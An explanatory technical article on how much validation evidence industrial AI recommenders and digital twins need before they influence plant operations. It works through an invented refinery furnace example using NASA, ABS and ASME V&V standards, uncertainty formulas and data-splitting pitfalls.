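# Evidence needed before an AI recommendation system or digital twin may influence industrial operations

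## What these systems do in a plant, and what it means to trust one

Refineries, chemical plants, power grids and ships need constant adjustments to fuel flows, pressures and repair dates as the feed, the weather and the condition of the equipment change. Software now helps choose these adjustments. A recommendation system is software that proposes an action to a person or a controller, such as a repair date or a new setpoint (the target value a controller tries to hold). The recommendation often relies on a digital twin, a model of one particular physical asset that engineers keep updated with data from that asset and use to inform decisions about it.

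Before such advice changes a physical process, the plant's owner needs evidence that the advice is good enough for the job. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reports a shared sentiment from several sessions with specialists that the publicity around digital twins currently exceeds their record of success.

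### One recommendation, from sensor to valve

A refinery furnace will serve as the running example. The furnace is invented, and so are all its numbers. Oil flows through steel tubes while burners heat the tubes from outside. The tube metal must stay below 650 °C, because hotter steel slowly stretches under pressure and can eventually rupture. The plant's data cover feed rates of 80 to 110 tonnes of oil per hour (t/h). Over the months coke, a hard carbon deposit, builds up inside the tubes and insulates the metal from the oil that cools it. Treating the tube wall as flat, the temperature of its hot outer surface is roughly

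T(metal) = T(oil) + q × (1/h + c/k + w/s)

where q is the heat passing through each square metre of wall, h measures how readily the oil takes up heat from the surface it touches, c and k are the thickness and conductivity of the coke, and w and s are the thickness and conductivity of the steel. If q is 50 kW/m² and k is 5 W/(m·K), each millimetre of coke makes the metal 10 °C hotter at the same heat flow. Nobody can see the coke while the furnace runs.

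Suppose the feed rate has risen from 95 to 100 t/h and the oil is leaving the furnace a little too cool. Flow meters and thermocouples (temperature sensors, here fixed to the tubes at a few points) send their readings to the plant's control system, and the twin reads them from there. It adjusts its estimate of the coke thickness until its calculated temperatures agree with the measured ones. It then predicts the peak tube-metal temperature, which may well lie between two thermocouples, for a range of possible fuel flows. An optimiser searches those flows for the one that restores the oil temperature with the least fuel while keeping the predicted peak under 650 °C. It proposes raising the fuel setpoint by 5%, which the twin predicts will raise the peak from 628 to 635 °C.

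That proposal appears on an operator's screen or goes straight to the fuel controller. Once the setpoint changes, the controller opens the valve until the measured fuel flow matches the new setpoint. The furnace warms over the following minutes, and new readings go back to the twin.

An error can enter anywhere on this route. A thermocouple may read low, or the twin may attribute the effects of a failing burner to coke. The optimiser adds another hazard because it searches for the setting that appears best. If the twin underestimates the temperature at some settings, the optimiser will tend to choose those settings. A twin can therefore be accurate on average over all fuel flows but less accurate at the ones the optimiser recommends.

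### Twin, simulation, learned recommender

A National Academies committee defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, is continually updated with data from that system, can predict, and informs decisions of value. The definition is broad enough to cover forests and hospital patients. The committee considers a two-way exchange central: data from the physical system change the model, and the model's output changes the physical system, either automatically or through people. Several specialists told the committee that the term has no agreed definition, so the label "digital twin" is very weak evidence of what a product contains.

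The exchange separates a twin from an ordinary simulation. A simulation that engineers made when they designed the furnace would assume clean tubes, so with 3 mm of coke in place, its calculated temperatures would be 30 °C too low. A twin that estimates the coke from current readings can follow the change. But this updating means that the model in use in June is not quite the one engineers tested in March, so the National Academies want checking to be continual.

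A purely data-driven recommender may not represent the tubes or the coke. Engineers fit it to operating records, and it reproduces whatever patterns link fuel, feed and temperature in those records. That can work very well. The National Academies consider a data-centred design appropriate where data are abundant and the decisions fall largely within the conditions that the data represent. Where a prediction must go well beyond the data, they favour a design built around a mathematical model of the system. Many industrial products use both approaches. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the German chemical company Evonik draws on more than a million pre-calculated process simulations for what it calls gray-box models, which combine machine learning with descriptions of the process's thermodynamics and reaction rates.

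Suppliers disagree about how far a learned system can go beyond its training data. Hussein Zein, a vice president of the automation company Emerson, warned in an Arabic-language interview, Asharq Al-Awsat's *How AI Narrows the Gap Between Planning and Operation in Oil Refineries*, that models based only on data may give recommendations that break physical laws, or fail in conditions absent from their training data. Emerson sells hybrid models. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes a learned controller from the Japanese firm Yokogawa and credits it with adapting to situations that its training did not explicitly include, and with needing no predefined model. But the article also says that Yokogawa first built a high-fidelity simulator of the plant and trained the controller on it. The controller therefore still depends on a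 model through its training, and any error in the simulator can end up in its behaviour. Neither article includes test results that would show how far a learned system could go beyond its training data at another plant.

### Degrees of authority

Plants give these systems very different amounts of power over the process. At the low end the software only supplies information. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas a Honeywell system watches a delayed coking unit, which turns heavy residue into lighter products and solid coke, and warns console operators of trouble ahead. According to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, it correctly forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. The operators work out what to do. (Five hits are encouraging, though anyone judging the tool would also want the number of false warnings and of events it missed.)

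In advisory mode, the software proposes a specific action and a person decides whether to carry it out. Evonik's models, for example, recommend operating conditions, which operators review before adjusting anything. Chemical Processing reports that after Evonik introduced a model-based dashboard on one distillation process in late 2024, daily steam consumption was 6% lower on average and the product stayed within specification. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the plant's control systems, which would mean that a person no longer decides on each change.

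In closed loop, the system's output changes the process without anybody approving each step. ENEOS (2024), the Japanese refiner, announced that an AI system had been running a crude distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery continuously since January 2024. The unit has as many as 930 sensors, and the system follows 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS's own assessment is that the system is more stable and more efficient than manual operation.

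Closed-loop systems rarely have unlimited control of a plant. Imubit's *Operational excellence in oil and gas*, a supplier's description of its product, says the controller writes setpoints only within limits chosen by the plant's engineers, while the safety systems stay separate. Engineer Live reports that Yokogawa and Aramco also left the existing safety and interlock functions intact at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Separate safeguards like these are independent protection layers, which work whether or not the recommendation system is right. On the invented furnace, one would be a trip that cuts off the fuel regardless of what the recommender has proposed. This independence needs monitoring, since *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint government guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists the bypassing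 of safety processes among the significant risks of putting AI into such plants.

Many projects move through these stages one at a time. According to an article in the refining magazine PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), controllers on one optimisation platform start in advisory mode so that operators can compare the advice with their own intuition before anyone closes the loop. Yokogawa's learning controller ran a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant for almost a year as a field test before the plant formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023).

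Each step up in authority removes a chance to stop a bad recommendation, so the evidence required should increase with the system's authority and the harm a wrong decision could do. The label alone can mislead, because an advisory system effectively runs in closed loop if the operator approves every proposal within two seconds.

### What engineers check

The plant first writes a statement of intended use, which specifies the decision the system may inform, the equipment it covers and the conditions under which it applies. For the furnace, the statement might be "proposing fuel setpoints to an operator, on this furnace, at 80 to 110 t/h". Without this statement, the plant has nothing definite to check the system against.

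Verification checks whether the software correctly performs the specified calculation. It should catch an error such as entering the conductivity of coke in the wrong units. Validation checks how closely the model matches the real system for its intended use. Verified code can still use a poor model of the furnace, such as one in which every burner gives the same heat. The National Academies make the same distinction and also define validation in terms of a model's intended uses. A twin may therefore be valid for planning next month's fuel purchases but not for running the tubes close to 650 °C.

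Parameter tuning means adjusting a model's constants to fit data, as the twin does with its coke thickness. Engineers often call this calibration, which is easily confused with the statistical use of the word. In statistics, a model's stated uncertainty is calibrated when it matches the observed error. If the twin gives a 95% interval for each temperature prediction, the true temperature should fall inside the interval about 95% of the time. A tuned model can match last month's readings and still give intervals that are far too narrow.

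### Capability and trust

Emerson and the Saudi oil company Aramco have reported that their hybrid models reach a prediction accuracy of up to 98.5% on selected refinery units. Zein told Asharq Al-Awsat that this figure is the best result, from catalytic reforming units and the units that regenerate their catalyst, and not an average over all units or sites. Teams are still extending the method to hydrocrackers and testing it there.

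The 98.5% is a demonstrated capability, meaning performance that a system has shown in stated tests under stated conditions. If the tests were sound, later events won't change that result. Justified trust is a judgement about the future. It means relying on the system for a given use to the extent that the evidence for that use warrants. The results from the reforming units show that the method can work, but a refiner considering such a model for a hydrocracker still has to find out whether it works there.

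Even on a single machine, a record of accurate predictions may not show that a twin can be trusted in a new use. Suppose a year of records shows that the furnace twin's predictions stayed close to the measured temperatures. The manager now wants to run at 118 t/h, which is outside the data. Or the rate stays at 100 t/h, but the coke is thicker than at any time in that year. Or nothing about the furnace changes, but the manager wants to close the loop, so no operator will catch an odd proposal. The record doesn't settle whether to trust the twin in any of these cases. Treating such a record as sufficient has had grave consequences, as with the impact model that NASA relied on before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

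*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of matching trust to a system's quality back to research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that a person always trusts a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract, and that the contract has to be explicit and tied to a context. In their account, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted when that capability causes the trust.

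The word "causes" implies a test, which is to make the system worse and see whether people trust it less. If the furnace operators rely on the recommender because of its handsome display, they will still trust it after a bad model replaces a good one. On this definition their trust was never warranted, even if the original model was excellent and never failed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted: an operator may rely on a system to the right degree for the wrong reasons. Such trust stays appropriate only until the system changes.

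Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe two ways trust in a system can be warranted. The first is that a user follows the system's reasoning and finds that it matches what good reasoning should look like. For example, an engineer might confirm that the twin's predicted temperature rises with coke thickness, which is reassuring but puts no bound on the error. The second is that the user relies on the system's behaviour in tests. They argue that the user is then trusting the evaluation, and that this trust holds only if the test cases resemble the cases to come. They imagine a classifier that does no better than coin-flipping overall, yet earns some trust because its users can tell on which cases it tends to be right. Conversely, a good average is not enough. The furnace twin's small average error over a year might hide large errors in the last weeks before the plant cleans out the coke, when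 the metal is hottest and the prediction matters most.

Their theory was built for systems to which people attribute intentions; for plainer automation they would speak of reliance. A fuel recommender is closer to plain automation, so justified trust here means that relying on it is warranted, regardless of how anyone feels about it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that researchers tend to measure both trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often people follow the advice. But a high acceptance rate doesn't show that reliance is warranted, because operators who accept 98% of proposals may be getting excellent proposals or may have stopped checking them.

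Engineers and regulators more often speak of justified confidence. *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023), which covers autonomous ferries among other things, cites a distinction between confidence and trust in which confidence is a short extrapolation from past observations, as when a passenger expects today's ferry to be on time because yesterday's was. That is a weak basis for relying on equipment that can hurt people. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), written with defence systems in mind, calls for statistical evidence over a range of scenarios, including edge cases and performance with people in the loop. Older readiness scales might accept one successful prototype demonstration.

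The final draft of an international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on some property, on the uncertainty about it, and on the conditions and length of time for which the statement applies. "The furnace twin is 98% accurate" sets almost none of these limits. A usable claim would be that following the recommendations will keep the peak tube-metal temperature below 650 °C in all but a stated, very small fraction of operating hours. It would apply at feed rates of 80 to 110 t/h, with an operator approving each change, until the next removal of coke. An engineer can look for evidence against that claim, and the plant can state in advance what would make it withdraw permission.

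## How much evidence a decision calls for

How accurate the furnace twin has to be depends on what the plant will do with its predictions. Suppose 95% of its errors in peak tube-metal temperature are smaller than 10 °C, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. That is accurate enough for a planner who wants to know roughly when to remove the coke, because 10 °C corresponds to about one millimetre of coke. An operator who raises the fuel on a predicted peak of 635 °C runs a risk of about 1 in 600 that the metal will exceed its 650 °C limit. With the same accuracy, the risk is about 1 in 6 if the predicted peak is 645 °C.

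An accuracy figure also doesn't show how serious a mistake would be or whether there are other grounds for the decision. Engineers in several industries therefore first consider how much harm could follow if the decision is wrong (the decision consequence) and how much it relies on the model rather than on other information (the model influence). The higher these are, the more evidence they want before anyone uses the model.

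### Consequence and influence

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) places consequence and influence on a five-by-five grid. The agency first issued the standard in 2008, after reviews prompted by the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Consequence runs from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death, permanent disability and the total loss of hardware. Influence runs from decisions that rest mainly on observations of the real system to those where the model is the only information available. Models in the red boxes of the grid are clear candidates for meeting every requirement of the standard. Managers and a technical authority use their discretion over models in the yellow boxes, and there is no pressing reason for those in the green boxes to comply.

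The same two factors appear in ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices. NASA (2026) notes in its handbook on applying the 2024 standard that V&V 40 adapts several of the agency's concepts. V&V 40 combines influence and consequence into "model risk", always for a stated "context of use", which is much the same as an intended use. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft risk-based framework that applies the method to AI models whose results support regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products.

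The reasoning used for spacecraft, medical devices and medicines applies reasonably well to refineries, but the circumstances differ. NASA explains that its systems are often one of a kind and that it can seldom test them in their working environment, so it depends on models more than most industries do. A running furnace produces new measurements every minute, so its owner can reasonably demand far more comparison of the model with the real equipment than a space agency can get before a launch.

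Neither factor accounts for how often a furnace recommender repeats its decision. If the optimiser proposed a fuel change every hour, each with an independent 1 in 600 chance of overheating the metal, the metal would exceed its limit about once every 25 days, even though the same risk may sound tolerable for a single change.

Two classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and offshore structures, have written guidance closer to industrial operations. DNV's recommended practice for digital twins, DNV-RP-A204, sets stricter requirements for twins with more critical functions. DNV also ranks twins by capability, from a standalone model at level 0 to an autonomous one at level 5. The capability level isn't enough to determine how much evidence a plant needs, because a twin that only predicts when a furnace tube will fail may matter more than an autonomous one that adjusts the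 office heating. The other society has published a worked scoring scheme.

### Scoring the furnace

The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) offer a sample formula for influence:

influence score = 2 × integration level + 2 − availability of other information

The integration level is 0 if the model only informs people, 1 if it supports a recommendation with a person in the loop, and 2 if the decision is fully autonomous. The score for other information is 0 if there is none. It is 1 if the decision also draws on limited data from the actual system or a similar one, or on credible results from another model, and 2 if it draws on both ample data and another credible model. This table gives the result for each of the nine combinations.

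| How the model enters the decision | No other information | Limited | Ample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 2 (medium) | 1 (low) | 0 (low) |
| Recommendation with a person in the loop | 4 (high) | 3 (medium) | 2 (medium) |
| Autonomous decision | 6 (high) | 5 (high) | 4 (high) |

A recommendation that a person approves with no other information scores 4, the same as an autonomous decision made with ample other information. An operator who has only the twin's number can hardly judge whether it is wrong. Advisory mode alone therefore doesn't reduce the need for evidence. Under this formula, it moves a system out of the high band only when the operator has and uses another source of information. Closed-loop operation always puts the influence in the high band.

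The second factor, consequence, has three levels in the sample. It is low if a failure of the decision won't lead to danger for people, the asset or the environment, medium if it could do so eventually, and high if it could do so immediately. A matrix then combines the two factors into a criticality level. Two mediums give medium, a medium and a high give high, and a low and a high give medium. (A low and a medium give either low or medium, depending on which factor is which.)

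With the furnace in advisory mode, the operator can see readings from a few thermocouples on the tubes, which counts as limited information. The influence score is 2 × 1 + 2 − 1 = 3, or medium. Overheated steel stretches slowly before it ruptures, so a bad fuel setpoint could eventually lead to danger, which makes the consequence medium too. Together, these ratings make the criticality medium, and the American Bureau of Shipping lets the sponsor of the checking decide how closely to follow the guidance. If the plant closes the loop, the influence score rises to 5 and the criticality to high. At that level, the Bureau strongly encourages a standardised and rigorous process.

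The medium rating depends on the operators continuing to check the thermocouples. If they stop, that other information no longer enters the decision, the score rises to 4 and the criticality becomes high, even though the software hasn't changed. A strict assessor might give no credit for the thermocouples even if the operators do check them, because the twin reads the same instruments, and one that reads low would mislead both the twin and the operator.

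NASA's grid rates the same furnace more severely. A ruptured tube can feed oil into a fire and kill someone, which makes the consequence catastrophic. The influence may be only moderate, since the decision also draws on measurements from the furnace, but the box is still red. The ratings differ because the sample from the American Bureau of Shipping grades consequence by how soon danger could follow, while NASA grades it by how bad the outcome could be. Unlike that sample, NASA's influence levels depend on what other information exists and don't account for whether a person approves the result.

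Severity seems the safer guide for slow damage that can end in a death. A delay helps only if somebody will notice the stretching in time, and that would itself need evidence. A refinery could adopt severity levels without abandoning the shipping scheme, since the categories in the guidance notes are samples that users may add to or replace.

The notes also recommend a fresh assessment for every use. Evidence that was adequate for one use may not be enough for a more critical one, so they suggest considering the highest criticality expected in future when first checking the model. A plant that intends to move to closed-loop control in two years would do well to start collecting the evidence for that now.

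### What moves a model up a level

A high criticality rating means a plant should be rigorous, but neither matrix specifies how much evidence it needs. The next step is to set a minimum for each kind of evidence. NASA divides the evidence into eleven factors and rates each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4.

Five factors concern how the developers built the model: the origin and quality of the data behind it, verification, validation, technical review, and the management of the development work. The other six concern a particular use of the model: how well the proposed use matches permitted and earlier uses, the quality of the input data, the treatment of uncertainty, the sensitivity of the results to changes in the inputs, and, again, technical review and the management of the work. To reach a level, a model must meet every condition for it.

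The levels for validation show what this means in practice. The right-hand column applies them to the furnace.

| Level | Main conditions | What the furnace twin would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear statement of the problem, and a sound conceptual model that addresses it | Engineers have agreed what the twin is for and checked that its account of heat, steel and coke makes sense |
| 2 | Agreement with measurements from a representative system, for at least some important outputs | Predictions match some of the important temperatures on a similar furnace |
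| 3 | Agreement with the real system in a representative environment, over a significant part of its operating range, for all important outputs | Predictions match every important temperature on this furnace, over much of its range of feed rates and coke thicknesses |
| 4 | Agreement with the real system in its operating environment, over the whole range, for all outputs | Predictions match every output on this furnace in normal service, from 80 to 110 t/h and from clean tubes to the thickest coke |

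From level 2 upwards, results from a more detailed model can be used instead of measurements, as long as that model meets the conditions for the level.

The step from level 2 to level 3 is difficult for the furnace. The plant can easily move from a similar furnace to its own, but it also needs good agreement for all the important outputs. The most important is the peak tube-metal temperature, which may occur between two thermocouples, where nobody measures it. On a strict reading, the twin could match every thermocouple for a year and still remain at level 2. To reach level 3, the engineers would have to measure the metal in more places or compare the twin with a more detailed model that had itself reached level 3.

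Level 4 requires the real system to be in service. NASA notes that many of its scientific missions consist of a single spacecraft, so validation can't exceed level 3 before the first flight. A refinery that wants a working twin on the first day of a new furnace has the same problem. On an existing furnace, level 4 is possible in principle, but the thickest coke appears only at the end of a run, so the engineers may have to wait for it.

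Some of the other factors can be just as demanding. For technical review, a formal review within the developer's organisation earns level 2 at most. Level 3 requires independent reviewers, and level 4 also requires them to reproduce the outcomes themselves. A supplier that offers only its own test report therefore can't get past level 2 on this factor, however good the tests were. The sensitivity level depends partly on how many of the model's variables and parameters engineers have studied to learn how the results respond to them. As a guideline, level 2 means fewer than 20%, level 3 means 20 to 50%, and level 4 means more than half, including all of the most sensitive ones.

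Learned recommenders may have problems earlier, with the origin of their data. NASA considers its approach suitable for most AI models that predict how a real system will respond. The handbook calls for validation data that are independent of the training data. It also suggests evidence that the training set was large enough and included abnormal conditions, and that the developers looked for coincidental patterns. If the training data are too clean, the model can't handle the noisy readings of real instruments. But suppliers often keep their training data private, even when they let customers inspect the finished model. Level 1 for data requires assessors to know the source of all significant data. If the supplier of the furnace recommender refused to disclose the source, a strict assessor would have to give the model a 0 on that factor, even if it had performed well in every test.

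The American Bureau of Shipping uses a shorter list of nine factors, based on NASA's, and rates each from 0 to 2. Its top level for validation requires all key outputs to agree with data from a real system in a representative environment. That is close to NASA's level 3, and the shipping scale has no equivalent of level 4. A supplier that advertises the top validation score may therefore have less evidence than NASA's level 4 requires, so a buyer should ask to see the comparison with real-system data.

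### Judgement behind the numbers

These scores are less objective than they look. The levels rank evidence, but there is no reason to think that the step from 1 to 2 adds as much assurance as the step from 3 to 4. The influence formula nevertheless does arithmetic with its levels. It counts the integration level twice, so moving from autonomous action to human approval has exactly the same effect on the result as moving from no other information to ample information. The American Bureau of Shipping's guidance notes do not derive this weighting from data.

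Defining the levels also takes a good deal of judgement. The guidance notes include a case study of a twin of a small unmanned underwater vehicle, used to test the vehicle's control software. The organisation rewrote the consequence levels for the component models. It rated the consequence high if wrong data from a component would stop the twin, and medium if the twin would keep running but might give inaccurate results. This may suit a software test bench, where a crash halts the work. For a furnace, the order should surely be reversed, because a twin that stops makes no proposals, while one that keeps running with a wrong temperature can cause the tubes to overheat.

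Someone who wants a favourable score can get one in several ways. A project team might describe the danger as eventual instead of immediate, or count a second display of the same thermocouple as other information. A vaguer model also agrees with measurements more easily, because at a minimum NASA requires only some overlap between the uncertainty intervals around the model's result and the measurement. NASA does require projects to define what counts as a favourable comparison, and a plant would be wise to include a maximum interval width in that definition. In the underwater-vehicle case, the development team did most of the checking itself. The scores weren't necessarily wrong, but the customer, which shared the final say on using the twin, had to decide largely on evidence that the developers had produced.

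A set of scores can show a decision-maker where the evidence is weakest, which a single accuracy figure or a general endorsement can't do. This works only if the scores stay separate. NASA advises against combining or comparing its factors and suggests plotting each one beside the project's minimum for it. Suppose the furnace twin gets 3 for data, 4 for verification, 2 for validation, 3 for review and 4 for management, and the plant requires at least 3 for each. The average is 3.2, which looks like a pass, but the separate scores show that the twin falls short on validation, which extra software testing can't make up for.

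How much this protects a plant depends on who sets the minimum and when. In NASA's system, program managers and a technical authority decide together what is acceptable. The American Bureau of Shipping allows a team whose evidence falls short to gather different evidence, revise the acceptance criteria or accept the model with limits on its use. Revising a criterion can be legitimate, for instance if the original figure was stricter than the decision needed. But a team that lowers the minimum after seeing the results can make any evidence sufficient. The plant should therefore record the original minimum, the change and the reason for it, and have someone outside the project approve the change.

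A model can also score well and still have a weakness that none of the factors covers. NASA's eleven factors don't include whether an operator would catch a bad recommendation, or whether an optimiser tends to pick the settings where the model is most wrong. NASA encourages projects to add factors, and a plant that wants to use a recommender should add at least these two. According to the handbook, complying with the standard's requirements also doesn't correlate with reaching any particular level, so a team can complete all the required paperwork and still score 1 for validation.

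## Comparing the model with measurements from the plant

The last step of validation is to subtract the measured value, such as a temperature, from the model's prediction. A poor model can still give a small difference if, for instance, the team compares a quantity that is easy to predict or tests the model on records used to train it. Most of the work is therefore in preparing the comparison.

### The quantity and the limit

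The furnace operator has to decide whether to increase the fuel flow, so the quantity to compare is the peak tube-metal temperature after the change. A supplier may prefer to report errors in the oil's outlet temperature, which is easy to measure. But the plant holds that temperature close to a target, so even a crude model predicts it well.

Engineers need to compare changes as well as levels. If 5% more fuel raises the peak by 14 °C instead of the predicted 7 °C, a twin that was exactly right before the change will be 7 °C too low after it. Past fuel changes in the plant's records offer only a partial check, because operators usually changed the fuel in response to something else, such as a new feed rate, that also affects the metal.

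The acceptance limit also depends on the decision. Suppose the plant lets the optimiser propose only settings with a predicted peak of 635 °C or lower, which is 15 °C below the limit for the steel. The engineers reserve 3 °C of that margin for overshoot while the furnace settles. The twin may then underestimate the peak by at most 12 °C. An overestimate reduces production but doesn't harm the tubes, so it can have a looser limit. The team should write down both limits before running the comparison.

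### Checking the code and the sensors

Engineers verify the software on cases with known answers before using plant data. For example, the flat-wall formula shows that 3 mm of coke raises the metal temperature by 30 °C at a heat flow of 50 kW/m². If the code returns 27 °C, engineers correct it before comparing its results with furnace measurements.

The engineers also estimate the numerical error. The twin divides each tube into segments and calculates one temperature for each, so a hot spot shorter than a segment is averaged out. The engineers halve the segment length and check how much the peak temperature changes. If it changes by about 1 °C, and by much less when they halve the length again, the numerical uncertainty is around 1 °C. If a team skips this step, a numerical error of +5 °C may cancel an error of −5 °C in the model's physics, and the model would appear to match the measurements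 perfectly until someone refined the grid.

Engineers need to check the measurements as carefully as the model. The National Academies treat the integrity of the data from the physical system as a key part of deciding whether a twin is fit for its purpose, and NASA's handbook has an appendix on the quality of validation data. A thermocouple that has come loose from its tube picks up heat from the surrounding gas, and an old one drifts. Engineers can compare a suspect thermocouple with a new one or with an infrared camera pointed through an inspection port. A heat balance helps to catch a bad flow meter, because the heat from the fuel has to equal the heat the oil gains plus the losses. The archive may also miss a short temperature peak, because many plants save storage by recording a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount.

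The furnace twin adjusts its coke thickness to fit the thermocouple readings, so good agreement with those readings afterwards is very weak evidence that the twin is accurate. To test the twin's temperatures elsewhere on the tube, the engineers can leave one thermocouple out of the updating and check whether the twin predicts that thermocouple's readings. They can also test its predictions for the next hour by storing each one before the reading arrives and then comparing the two.

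### Why random splitting flatters a model

ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) defines a validation prediction as one whose matching measurements were not used to develop the model. Data scientists often try to meet this condition by shuffling the records and setting aside a random fifth for testing. That works if the records are independent, but two readings taken a minute apart from the same furnace are nearly identical.

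Suppose the plant stores one record a minute. After a random split, 96% of the test minutes have a training minute immediately before or after them. If the metal temperature rarely moves by more than 0.5 °C in a minute, a model that copies the nearest training record will nearly always be within 0.5 °C of the measured value, though it contains nothing about fuel, feed or coke. A learned recommender can do much the same if its inputs indicate when each record was made, as the date or the tonnes of oil processed since the last cleaning would.

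Suppose the team instead withholds the last 30 days before a cleaning. If the coke adds 0.2 °C a day, it alone makes the copying model's prediction 6 °C too low by the end, and any change in fuel or feed adds to the error. The random split tested how well the model could fill gaps of a minute or two between known values, but an operator needs predictions of the future, where there are no later readings to copy.

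A plant with several years of records can train the model on earlier runs between cleanings and test it on a complete later run. A gap between the training and test periods that is longer than a typical disturbance keeps the same disturbance from appearing in both. A twin may keep updating during the test, but only with readings that would have arrived by the time of each update.

Splitting the data by time doesn't always keep later information out of the model's inputs or its selection. A laboratory result may carry the time of the sample even though the plant received it six hours later. Smoothing can mix later readings into earlier values. And if a team tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the withheld month, that month has effectively become training data. The team can guard against this by withholding another period and not looking at it until the model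 is final.

When the data are split properly into fitting and test sets, the engineers have less evidence than they thought. A 30-day month contains 43,200 minutes but at most one end of a coke run, when the metal is hottest. A furnace cleaned twice a year provides only two tests a year of the model under those conditions.

### What the thermocouples allow

ASME's V&V 20, a standard for models of fluid flow and heat transfer, gives a formula for the comparison. The error is the simulated value S minus the measured value D:

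E = S − D

The validation uncertainty says how well the engineers know that error as a measure of the model's own faults:

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²)

Here u_num is the numerical uncertainty, u_input is the uncertainty from inputs such as the feed rate or the conductivity of coke, and u_data is the measurement uncertainty. Adding the squares assumes that the three errors are independent.

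Suppose a thermocouple not used to update the twin reads 632 °C where the twin calculates 628 °C, so E = −4 °C. With u_num = 1 °C, u_input = 3 °C and u_data = 4 °C, u is √26, or about 5.1 °C. The model's own error then lies roughly between −9.1 and +1.1 °C, one standard uncertainty either side of E. For about 95% confidence, assuming normally distributed errors, the engineers would use two standard uncertainties, which gives −14.2 to +6.2 °C. This wider range extends past the plant's limit, an underestimate of 12 °C, so the comparison hasn't shown that the twin meets the limit, even though the observed error is only a third of it.

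If the plant installs thermocouples with an uncertainty of 1 °C and the error stays at −4 °C, u falls to 3.3 °C and the lower end of the range moves to −10.6 °C. The twin now passes, although nobody has changed it. With the old thermocouples, even E = 0 would leave a range of about ±10 °C, so this comparison could not show an accuracy of 5 °C, however good the model was.

Repeating the comparison tends to average out random errors, but it doesn't remove a fixed offset. A thermocouple that reads 4 °C low will do so every time. If the twin also uses similarly biased thermocouples to estimate the coke, its temperatures will be too low as well and E will stay close to zero. The errors are then no longer independent, so the formula makes the twin seem more accurate than it is. An infrared camera would be a better check because it is unlikely to share the fault.

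Some of the uncertainty in the comparison still applies when the plant uses the model elsewhere. Sandia National Laboratories calls this "traveling" uncertainty and distinguishes it from uncertainty that belongs only to the test. For example, uncertainty about the conductivity of coke affects later predictions, while the error of the test thermocouple does not.

Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) explain in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that validation in the standard means assessing a model's error, whether or not the result satisfies any requirement. A supplier who advertises a model as "validated to V&V 20" may therefore mean only that somebody estimated the error. The buyer still has to ask how large the error was and decide whether the model is good enough.

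### The parts and the whole

Engineers often validate a complex model in stages, from single components up to the complete system. ASME calls this a hierarchy of validation. For the furnace, they could measure the heat from one burner on a test rig and the conductivity of a coke sample in a laboratory. Engineers can find the cause of an error much more easily with tests like these than by comparing the model with the whole furnace.

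A model can be inaccurate even when each component seems accurate enough on its own, though. Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, warn that "insignificant" discrepancies in the components of a grid model accumulate over time until their combined effect matters. If five parts of the furnace twin each make the predicted peak 3 °C too low, the prediction is 15 °C too low, which is a larger error than the plant allows. Component tests also can't reveal that a component is missing from the model.

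A test of the whole system can miss errors in its parts, because two errors can cancel under the test conditions and add up under others. Plants therefore need to test the parts separately as well as together. The National Academies found that methods for assessing accuracy are mature for some models of a single component or discipline, but less so for models that couple many of them, as most industrial twins do.

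### How tuning hides wrong physics

Suppose that at the normal heat flow of 50 kW/m², the oil film and the steel together make the metal 60 °C hotter than the oil, and each millimetre of coke adds another 10 °C. One burner has weakened, so the tube next to it receives only 40 kW/m², and the coke there is 4 mm thick. At this lower heat flow, the film and steel account for 48 °C and the coke for 32 °C, so the metal is 80 °C hotter than the oil.

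The twin assumes that every burner gives full heat. It can match the 80 °C difference exactly by setting the coke to 2 mm (60 + 20 = 80), but this is half the true thickness. When a technician repairs the burner, the real difference rises to 60 + 40 = 100 °C, while the twin, which did not account for the fault, still predicts 80 °C. With an error of 20 °C, metal predicted to be at 635 °C would actually be above its limit.

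Parameter tuning can hide a missing piece of physics by adjusting a constant to make up for its effect. A close fit after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct. The more adjustable constants a model has, the more faults tuning can hide.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed representing the missing physics explicitly. In a simplified form, their equation is

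measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where x stands for the operating conditions, θ for the constants to be tuned and ε for the measurement error. The new term, δ(x), is the discrepancy, which is how far the model would miss reality even with the right constants. Statisticians estimate it together with θ, starting from a probability distribution that expresses what they already believe about it.

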